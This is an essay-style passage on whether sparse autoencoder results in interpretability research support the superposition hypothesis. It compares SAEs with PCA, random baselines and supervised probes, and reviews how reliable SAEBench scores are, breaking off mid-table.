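# Testing sparse autoencoder claims against other ways of decomposing a neural network

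## Sparse autoencoders and the superposition hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, into simpler parts. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. By early 2025, SAEs and their close relatives were the field's most popular way of decomposing a network without labeled data, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

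Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are appealing because people can often describe the parts they return in a few words. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, split that layer's states into 4,096 parts, and judged the typical part to be interpretable. Researchers now cite such results as evidence about the networks themselves, particularly for the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features (properties of its input) in a layer than the layer has dimensions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the millions of parts that SAEs have extracted from larger models among the evidence for superposition, but add that it remains a hypothesis in large language models.

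One problem with this inference is that an SAE is designed to return many directions, with only a few in use at once. It will do so whether or not the network under study stores anything in superposition.

### Activations, features and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, which is a vector $x$ with as many entries as the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean. No definition of a feature satisfies everyone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which worked out the superposition hypothesis in detail, considers three definitions and is written with the third in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.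 The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

In the simplest account of how a network represents features, each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and the activation for a token is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, gave a famous early sign of this. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Another reason to expect directions is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it can pick out a direction in one step, which it could not do with a feature stored nonlinearly.

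Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this linear account, in which some concepts have directions, from a strong version, in which all concepts do. They find good support for the weak version and considerable evidence against the strong one. An SAE relies on something close to the strong version because it approximates the whole activation as a sum of directions.

Interpretability would be easier if every feature's direction ran along the axis of a single neuron. Some do. For example, the vision model InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is called polysemantic.

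Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions are 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. There are still only two features in two dimensions, and a rotation separates them perfectly.

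While trying to train networks without superposition, Bricken and colleagues found a less obvious way for neurons to become polysemantic. Suppose a layer has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise spreads its guess over three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even though the layer has no superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is by itself weak evidence for superposition.

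### What superposition is

In the picture that Elhage and colleagues propose, an activation in a layer of $n$ dimensions is a sparse, non-negative sum of $m$ feature directions, with $m$ larger than $n$ (their paper uses the two letters the other way round):

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i d_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad m > n$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one token. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so some of the $m$ feature directions must overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study of the same toy model, notes that the vectors can all be orthogonal only when the represented features do not outnumber the dimensions.

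Overlap has a cost. Suppose the network reads feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto $d_i$, with all directions of length 1. It gets

$$d_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

and the second term is interference from the other features. High-dimensional spaces help to keep it small, because the number of directions that can lie almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with $n$, so each product $d_i \cdot d_j$ can be tiny. Sparsity helps more directly. If each feature is absent from most tokens, most of the $a_j$ are zero and the sum has few terms.

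Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial inputs in which each entry stood for a feature and was zero with some fixed probability (the sparsity), or otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They then trained a tiny network to compress each input into a narrow layer and reconstruct it using a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the data.

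The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighboring directions lie 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, projecting onto its two neighbors gives about 0.31 and onto the two far directions about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the neighbors' positive ones. When two features that are not neighbors are active together, their sum points exactly along the direction of the absent feature between them. The reading is 0.62 for that absent feature and 0.19 for each of the two real ones, so the network gets this input badly wrong. At 90% sparsity, though, two or more of the five features are active on only about 8% of inputs, against 81% at 50% sparsity, so storing the extra features can be worth the occasional error.

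This experiment proves that superposition can occur in a neural network, but not that it occurs in language models, because the experimenters designed the data to have sparse features, and more of them than the layer had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and their first open question is whether there is a statistical test for superposition.

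### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is true, it suggests a way to look for the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that because superposition helps a network only when features are sparse, one may be able to recover them by looking for a set of directions whose sparse combinations can reproduce every activation. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience had long studied this problem as sparse dictionary learning, where the dictionary is the list of directions. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more entries than the space has dimensions.

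An SAE is a cheap approximate method for that problem. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, $z$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

Each of the $M$ entries is a latent. A latent has a direction that it reads, which is a row of the matrix $W_e$, and a direction that it writes, a column of $W_d$; the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Researchers usually set $M$ to some multiple of the layer's dimension. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, from 8 billion recorded activations. Training minimizes the average of

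$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over those activations. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, punishes activity among the latents, and the researcher picks $\lambda$ to set the balance between the two. It is also usual to fix the length of every write direction at 1, since otherwise the SAE could shrink all of its $z_i$, lengthen the columns of $W_d$ to compensate, and lower the penalty without switching a single latent off.

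In the standard ReLU version given above, the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be strongly active. The TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each token. The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged.

Two numbers commonly describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Unexplained variance (FVU) is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction misses,

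$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation; explained variance is one minus this share. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Allowing more latents per token makes reconstruction easier, so neither number means much without the other. Nor does FVU measure how far the missing part matters to the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, after which its loss matched that of a model trained with only a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

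### Usefulness, recovery and superposition

Someone who reports that SAEs work may mean any of three things. The usefulness claim is that SAE latents help people do something better than other tools do. The recovery claim is that the latents are the features the model itself uses. The superposition claim is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

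As evidence that SAEs are useful, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work that used them to generate hypotheses, for example about which concepts predict how many readers engage with a news headline. The latents included one for protest and dissent and another for "how to" questions. A latent that leads a social scientist to a hypothesis that holds up is useful even if the language model never uses that direction in its own computation. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that simple baselines have mostly beaten SAEs at detecting or steering concepts the researcher can already name, so a claim that SAEs are useful needs to specify the task.

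Evidence for recovery has to involve the model's behavior. Bricken and colleagues observe that SAE training does not use the effects of a latent's direction on the model's output, so those effects can serve as a check. If a latent seems to stand for Arabic text, and raising it makes the model more likely to produce Arabic, then that direction plausibly matters to the computation. The check does not test superposition, since a model with fewer features than dimensions could pass it for every latent. It also gives only partial support for recovery. Researchers have found one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the direction is the only or the complete representation of refusal.

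The same survey reports evidence against recovery. When researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents reappear. A model may have so many features that each run finds a different sample of them, but this explanation makes the recovery claim harder to test. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

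The pentagon network is evidence only for the superposition claim, since no SAE was involved. Elhage and colleagues also offer some indirect evidence from real networks. Their theory predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and in InceptionV1 the share of polysemantic neurons rises in the later layers, which probably detect rarer, more specific features. I think this is weak evidence, because polysemanticity has other causes.

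### The circularity

The argument from SAEs to superposition runs like this:

1. Researchers assume that every activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, and that there are more features than dimensions.
2. On that assumption they design a tool that searches for a sparse, overcomplete set of directions. Bricken and colleagues are open about the motive: they split the layer into more parts than it has neurons because they believe that it probably uses superposition.
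3. The tool returns a sparse, overcomplete set of directions. The researcher chose its size, $M$ (less any latents that never activate), and controlled its sparsity through $\lambda$ or $k$.
4. People look at the text on which each latent is most active and find many of the latents readable.
5. The readable latents outnumber the dimensions, and researchers conclude that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is what step 1 assumed.

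The argument depends on step 4, because readability is the only result in the list that the design does not dictate. Readability supports the hypothesis only if a layer without superposition would be unlikely to produce it, and in some simple cases such a layer would produce readable latents too. Elhage and colleagues mention a set of 16 stimuli from the neuroscience literature that pairs four shapes with four colors. Suppose a layer of eight dimensions gives each shape and each color its own dimension, so it holds eight features without superposition. An SAE with eight latents can rebuild any activation using two of them, such as "red" and "triangle", each at strength 1. An SAE with 16 latents can rebuild it equally well using one, such as "red triangle", at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 sum falls from 2 to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favors the larger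 dictionary. The larger SAE then has 16 readable latents, although the layer has only eight dimensions and stores only eight features.

Good L0 and FVU scores do not show that a sparse autoencoder has found real structure in the data. Sharkey and colleagues note that as dictionaries grow larger and sparser, they approach a limit of one latent per datapoint. At that limit, L0 is 1 and FVU is 0 for any finite dataset, whatever its structure. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one latent of a smaller dictionary into several narrower ones, so counting readable latents does not give the number of features.

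The reasoning is most circular when the SAE itself supplies the measurement. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes measuring superposition with SAEs. In toy models, where the features are known, it can compare its results with a value computed directly from the weights. In a language model the true features are unknown, so the assumption built into the SAE goes unchecked. The linear account risks the same circularity. Sharkey and colleagues list the success of SAEs in finding seemingly interpretable latents as support for the weak version of that account, but SAEs already assume linear directions.

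The superposition hypothesis may still be true. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it is fundamentally valid or "merely pragmatically useful", and finding more readable latents with more SAEs will not settle this. Comparing an SAE with a method that makes different assumptions, on the same activations, might. Principal component analysis, for example, can never return more directions than the activations have dimensions. If SAEs succeed because of superposition, a method with that limit should do noticeably worse.

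## What a rival decomposition can and cannot test

Researchers can compare an SAE with many methods, including principal component analysis (PCA). Some are SAEs with part of the learning switched off, some split the same activations under different assumptions, and some learn from labels. If the SAE does no better, the reason to worry depends on which kind of method it was compared with.

### Three kinds of comparison

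A random baseline is a version of a method in which the part that is supposed to learn is fixed at random. In one baseline from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the SAE's write directions keep their random starting values while training adjusts the rest. If the write directions are the model's features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat this baseline. If the two score about the same, random directions can pass the test, so passing it is no evidence that the SAE has recovered the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues found small gaps on several standard scores. A tie does not prove that the trained SAE learned nothing, since the baseline's encoder also learns from the activations and the score may be too coarse to show a real difference.

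A rival decomposition splits the same activations, or the same computation, under different assumptions. PCA, for example, looks for perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) notes that, for a given number of components, no other linear autoencoder preserves more information. PCA has no preference for sparsity and cannot have more components than the activations have dimensions. If it still did as well as an SAE on some test, that test would give no reason to believe in a sparse, overcomplete set of features, though such a set might still exist.

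A supervised method learns from examples that people have labeled as containing a concept or not. The most common is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labeled activations. Labels are a large advantage, so researchers tend to treat a supervised score as a ceiling. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate a chosen variable in a model's computation, calls its supervised method a "skyline" for the unsupervised ones. If an SAE scores below the supervised method, we can conclude only that labels help.

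A supervised method can also show that a good dictionary exists for an SAE to find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) used labels to build dictionaries for a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. These dictionaries approximated the activations well with as few as three active features, and the researchers could change a name by swapping one feature for another. An SAE that finds no such dictionary in the same activations has missed one. But these results do not show that the model uses the labeled features, because people chose the labels.

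Comparing an SAE with a supervised probe is the most direct test of the claim that SAEs are useful, because someone who already has labels for a concept has little reason to use an SAE that detects it less well than the probe does.

### Three directions in a plane

Two small examples show how much a reconstruction score can leave open. In the first, a layer has two dimensions and the model stores three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

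$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Exactly one feature is active on each token, at strength 1, and each is active a third of the time. The mean activation is zero and the covariance is

$$C = \frac13 \sum_{i=1}^{3} d_i d_i^\top = \frac13 \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12 I$$

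PCA takes the eigenvectors of $C$ as its axes. Here the variance is ½ in every direction, so any perpendicular pair of axes is as good as any other. Two principal components rebuild every point exactly, but they don't show that there are three features. An SAE with one latent along each $d_i$ also rebuilds every point exactly, so both methods have an FVU of 0. The SAE activates one latent for each point, so its L0 is 1, while PCA's L0 is 2 for all but a few choices of axes.

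Three features in two dimensions is superposition, so the SAE gives the right answer here. But the same arrangement of points can arise without superposition. Suppose a three-dimensional layer gives each of three mutually exclusive features its own dimension, so that every activation is $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,1)$. After subtracting the mean, the three points lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The two cases can be told apart only if the features vary in strength. Activations then spread through all three dimensions if each feature has its own dimension, but stay in the plane if the features are superposed.

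### Points on a circle

Now suppose that the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, as they might if the model stored a continuous quantity such as the time of day. No direction is special. The covariance is again $\tfrac12 I$, so PCA returns the same result as before, with two components explaining all the variance.

Place $M$ latents at even spacing around the center and allow one to be active at a time. A point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest latent has a best strength of $\cos\varphi$ along that latent, which leaves an error of squared length $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle is equally likely to take any value between $-\pi/M$ and $\pi/M$, and the total variance is 1, so

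$$\mathrm{FVU}(M) = \frac{M}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/M}^{\pi/M} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac{M}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{M}$$

Three latents leave about 29% of the variance unexplained, and twelve leave about 2.3%. For larger $M$, the unexplained fraction is close to $\pi^2/(3M^2)$, so doubling the number of latents cuts it to about a quarter.

Good sparse reconstruction does not imply that a model's features are discrete, or that there are more of them than dimensions. The twelve-latent SAE would have an L0 of 1 and explain almost 98% of the variance, and each latent would be easy to describe, perhaps as "around two o'clock". But the model represents one continuous quantity in two dimensions, and whoever trained the SAE chose the number of latents.

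The two examples differ in how the error falls as the dictionary grows. With three discrete features it drops to zero at three latents, while on the circle it keeps shrinking. This difference is hard to interpret in a real model, which may have very many features of unequal frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that if all features are discrete and their frequencies follow a power law, the SAE's total loss also declines smoothly, as a power law in the number of latents.

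The same paper checks whether trained SAEs behave like the hand-built ones. ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, divided the circle into arcs with one latent for each. The loss kept improving until there were dozens of latents. Tiling like this could leave too few latents for other features. In a simulation with one common continuous feature and many discrete ones, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in SAEs trained on real models. When they let the distance from the center vary as well as the angle, their SAEs did not tile, and the loss soon stopped improving as latents were added. The 2.3% figure does not depend on that distance, provided the distance varies independently of the angle. So whether an SAE tiles depends on its training objective as well as the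 shape of the data.

Language models have some continuous features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B text in which mainly one thing varied, such as the day of the week, the temperature or a color. A PCA of the activations showed smooth curves and surfaces, and moving an activation along them changed the model's output smoothly. They then trained five designs of SAE on the same layer and examined those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The latents covered the curves in overlapping pieces. To represent years, most SAEs used some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupied. The researchers picked these concepts in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how common continuous features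 are.

Reconstruction quality can be a misleading test of an SAE even when the features are discrete. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%.

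### What a fair comparison holds equal

The circle also shows that the choice of what to match can easily decide which method wins. If each method may use all its components, PCA's two components leave no error, while the SAE's twelve latents, with one active per point, leave 2.3%. If each method may use only one component per point, the SAE wins, because PCA leaves 50%, or 18% when each point can use whichever of the two axes is closer. Both comparisons are valid, but reporting only one of them determines which method looks better.

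The methods should at least decompose the same layer's activations on the same text. The number of components and L0 both need reporting, and it helps to vary L0, since the methods' ranking can change with it. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs and baselines at five target values of L0 between 80 and 320, with the same starting weights, data order and settings throughout. Compute is harder to match. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU, whereas PCA needs little more than a covariance matrix. A method that does worse after less training may only need more training.

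A comparison of unsupervised methods can depend on labels in ways that are easy to miss. *MIB* tests these methods by using labels to learn a mask that selects the few components that best match the variable of interest. It does this for PCA, SAEs and plain neurons alike, so the test is fair between them, but none of the scores is purely unsupervised. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) used the benchmark to test a method that splits activation space into regions, each with its own local directions. On a multiple-choice task, this method beat SAEs by up to 15 points. The other methods' scores came from the *MIB* paper, so the test was the same for all of them, but their dictionary sizes and training budgets may not have been equal.

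A method usually does well on the quantity it optimizes. PCA has the lowest error of any linear method by construction, so comparing FVU at a fixed number of components favors it. Comparing sparsity favors an SAE, since its training rewards sparsity directly. A test that neither method was trained on, such as the effect of a component on the model's output, is better evidence.

The usual error measure can also fail by itself when a few extremely large activation values put nearly all the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found models in which the first principal component held up to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE could then explain 99.96% of the total while missing 33% of the variance outside that component. That component alone would score almost as well, so the near-tie would not be evidence about features. Delisle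 and Tan suggest removing the component before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. A comparison in such a model should at least report the error on the remaining variance.

### Counting bits

L0 counts the active latents but ignores the size of the dictionary they come from, which is how a dictionary with one latent per datapoint gets a perfect score. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging SAEs by description length instead. Imagine sending the activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each token, the message has to name the active latents and give their values. Naming one latent out of $M$ takes $\log_2 M$ bits, and if each value takes $B$ bits, the total is at most about

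$$\mathrm{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

An SAE on the small language model GPT-2, with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, describes each token's activation in 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because it explained only 93% of the variance.

They also consider the extreme case of one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives only about 2,006. The larger figure seems to come from multiplying the bits for the name by the bits for the value instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the SAE still needs the fewest bits, but by a smaller margin. The formula also omits the bits needed to send the dictionary, on the grounds that it is sent only once. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) does the same.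 This omission is reasonable for 25,000 latents, but not for a dictionary with an entry for every possible text.

We can apply the formula to the two planar examples, using 7 bits per value plus a sign bit where values can be negative. Two principal components take 16 bits per point, with no bits needed to identify them because both are always active. For the three discrete directions, the SAE takes only $7 + \log_2 3 \approx 8.6$ bits. For the circle, an SAE with twelve latents takes 10.6 bits but leaves out 2.3% of the variance. Exact reconstruction requires two active latents, which takes 17.2 bits with three latents 120 degrees apart, slightly more than PCA. So description length can distinguish the two examples only if both methods have to reach the same error.

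Description length also penalizes some needless splitting of latents, but not all. If two features A and B sometimes occur together, adding a third latent for the combination always lowers L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it lowers the description length only when A and B occur together often enough. In the earlier example of four shapes and four colors, however, eight latents with two active take $2(7+3) = 20$ bits, while 16 latents for the combinations, with one active, take $7+4 = 11$. A single latent for "red triangle" therefore scores better than separate latents for "red" and "triangle", as it does on L0.

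Description length applies to any method that produces a code, so it can also rank methods with different assumptions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries whose unit is a block of several directions, so that a curve such as the circle can take up one block. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, these dictionaries described the data in fewer bits than SAEs did, and the typical concept had two to four dimensions. On artificial data, they recovered the true parts with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, against about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. That result is weaker evidence, because the data were generated from the same assumption that was built into the blocks.

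### What each design can find

Changing the type of SAE changes the assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space, even when the loss stays the same. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each design can isolate only concepts whose arrangement fits its encoder. A ReLU latent is active wherever $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. The same holds for JumpReLU. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input, so each latent's active region is shaped like a wedge or pyramid. That suits concepts that differ in angle, but a fixed $k$ uses the same number of latents on every input, however many dimensions the concept occupies.

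They tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. When a flat boundary could separate a cluster, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a latent that matched it with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 1. For a cluster close to the origin, which no flat boundary could separate, their best F1 score was below about 0.5. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions.

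Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from a learned point, and it scored 1 on both the easy and the hard cluster. It also had the most specialized latents on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on the vision model DINOv2. The artificial clusters were bound to favor SpaDE, since the researchers built both the data and the design around the same two properties. The DINOv2 result is more informative, although the concepts there were image classes chosen by people, with only one per image. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

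If SAEs that differ only in their encoders can find different concepts in the same activations, a concept's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The table lists the larger differences between methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) builds non-negative data from non-negative parts. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, and parameter decomposition splits the model's weights. As before, $n$ is the number of dimensions.

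| Method | What it splits | Limit on number of components | Sign of values | Sparsity | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | Activations, along the existing axes | $n$ | Depends on the activation function | Whatever the model has | No |
| PCA | Activations | $n$ | Either | None | No |
| ICA | Activations | $n$ in the standard version | Either | Not required, but common | No |
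| NMF | Non-negative activations | Researcher's choice, normally below $n$ | Non-negative, as are the directions | Not required, but common | No |
| SAE | Activations | Researcher's choice, usually above $n$ | Non-negative | Penalty, threshold or fixed count | No |
| SAE with random write directions | Activations | Same as the SAE | Non-negative | Same as the SAE | No |
| Block dictionary | Activations | Researcher's choice | Either | Few blocks active, any values within a block | No |
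| Transcoder | The step from a layer's input to its output | Researcher's choice, usually above $n$ | Non-negative | Same as the SAE | No |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights | Researcher's choice | Either | Few parts needed on any input | No |
| Linear probe | Nothing; it finds a direction for a concept | One per labeled concept | Either | Optional | Yes |

An SAE and PCA differ in three of these columns: the limit on components, the sign of the values and sparsity. Any of the three could explain why an SAE does better, and only the limit on components has to do with superposition. A sparse dictionary with exactly $n$ latents, like the smallest one Bricken and colleagues trained, would help to separate them. If larger dictionaries clearly beat one of that size at the same L0, the extra directions help. They might still be tiling a curve, as on the circle, where twelve latents do better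 than two although the model stores a single quantity.

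## Random baselines and the reliability of the scores

Korznikov and colleagues found small gaps in score between trained SAEs and versions with random parts. This could mean that the trained SAEs had learned little or that the scores are too coarse. To tell which, we need to know how the scores work, how noisy they are, and how a deliberately bad dictionary scores.

### How the four scores work

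Four of the scores come up repeatedly in the comparisons below. All of them belong to SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs.

Automated interpretation measures how well a short description of a latent predicts when the latent activates. The software picks latents at random, 1,000 by default, and collects the texts on which each is most active. A language model reads those texts and writes a description, such as "percent signs". Another language model uses the description to predict which of a set of new texts activate the latent. The score measures how well these predictions match the latent's actual activity. Korznikov and colleagues use 100 test texts per latent, half of which activate it, so guessing scores 0.5.

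Sparse probing measures whether a concept that people have labeled, such as a person's profession, is concentrated in a few latents. For each concept, the software compares each latent's average activation on texts with and without the concept, and keeps the $k$ latents that differ most. It trains a linear probe on only those $k$ activations and reports the probe's accuracy on new texts. The score can be used to rank SAEs, but it doesn't measure whether the chosen latents do as well as a probe on the full activation.

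Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing a few latents damages one concept and leaves related ones alone. In the standard setup there are four professions, with a probe for each. For profession $c$, the software finds the $N$ latents whose removal most damages that profession's probe and sets them to zero. If $\Delta_{c'}(c)$ is the resulting drop in accuracy of the probe for profession $c'$, then

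$$\mathrm{TPP}_N = \frac14 \sum_{c} \Big[ \Delta_c(c) - \frac13 \sum_{c' \ne c} \Delta_{c'}(c) \Big]$$

If removing ten latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by five points and that of the other three probes by an average of one point, nurses add 0.04 to the sum, much less than they would if the separation were perfect.

RAVEL measures how cleanly someone can edit a fact through the latents. For example, in a sentence about Paris, the software encodes the word "Paris" with the SAE, replaces some of its latents with the values they have for "Tokyo", and writes the result back into the model. It learns which latents to replace from labeled examples. The cause score is high if the model now predicts that Paris is in Japan, and the isolation score is high if it still predicts that Parisians speak French. The main RAVEL score is the average of the two. An edit with no effect would score 0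 on cause and close to 1 on isolation, so a RAVEL score near 0.5 does not show that the edit worked.

### An audit of the scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited these four scores and two others from SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to build. One of the two is sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 labeled datasets instead of five and tunes the probe's penalty by cross-validation. The other, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a probe for, say, profession, trained on data in which profession and gender always go together. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

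The audit began with noise. Chanin scored one SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. If $s$ is the standard deviation across the five runs, two SAEs with one run each differ reliably only when the gap between them exceeds

$$t \, s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

where $t \approx 2.78$ is the 95% threshold for a standard deviation estimated from five runs. This works out at 0.004 for RAVEL, 0.016 for automated interpretation, and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. TPP with 50 latents has a threshold of 0.083, almost as large as the score itself, which averaged 0.094.

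RAVEL's low noise is a little misleading because it applies only to the average of the cause and isolation scores. The average had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but each score had one of nearly 0.02, which can happen only if the two move in opposite directions from run to run. Either score alone is therefore a poor basis for comparison.

Chanin then tracked the scores during training, reasoning that a good score should rise as an SAE learns. The test used two SAE designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, at two sparsity levels each. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so individual tokens can use more or fewer. Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. TPP and SCR scores with 50 or more latents fell during training for all four SAEs.

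The remaining scores rose with training but separated the SAEs less well than reconstruction error did. Chanin divided the spread of the SAEs' average scores by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretation. On four SAEs that were more alike, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the SAEs. These were four reconstruction measures, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL. With one-latent sparse probing, a different SAE scored best for each seed.

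A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a generator of artificial activations built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It combines 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in trees where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and measured how closely their write directions matched the true ones. On features the SAEs had room for, sparse probing ranked the SAEs in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 for single features and for most combinations. TPP had a correlation of about zero at its usual setting of ten latents. SCR's correlation was 0.65 at ten latents but −0.64 at 500. Even at ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, made of the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

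Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text and a real model, so this check could not cover them. But Chanin ran all six scores on two sabotaged versions of another Gemma Scope SAE. In one version, every latent kept its read direction but received another latent's write direction. In the other, the weights were random and a threshold kept L0 the same. The probing scores here use five latents, and TPP and SCR use ten.

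| Score | Trained SAE | Write directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
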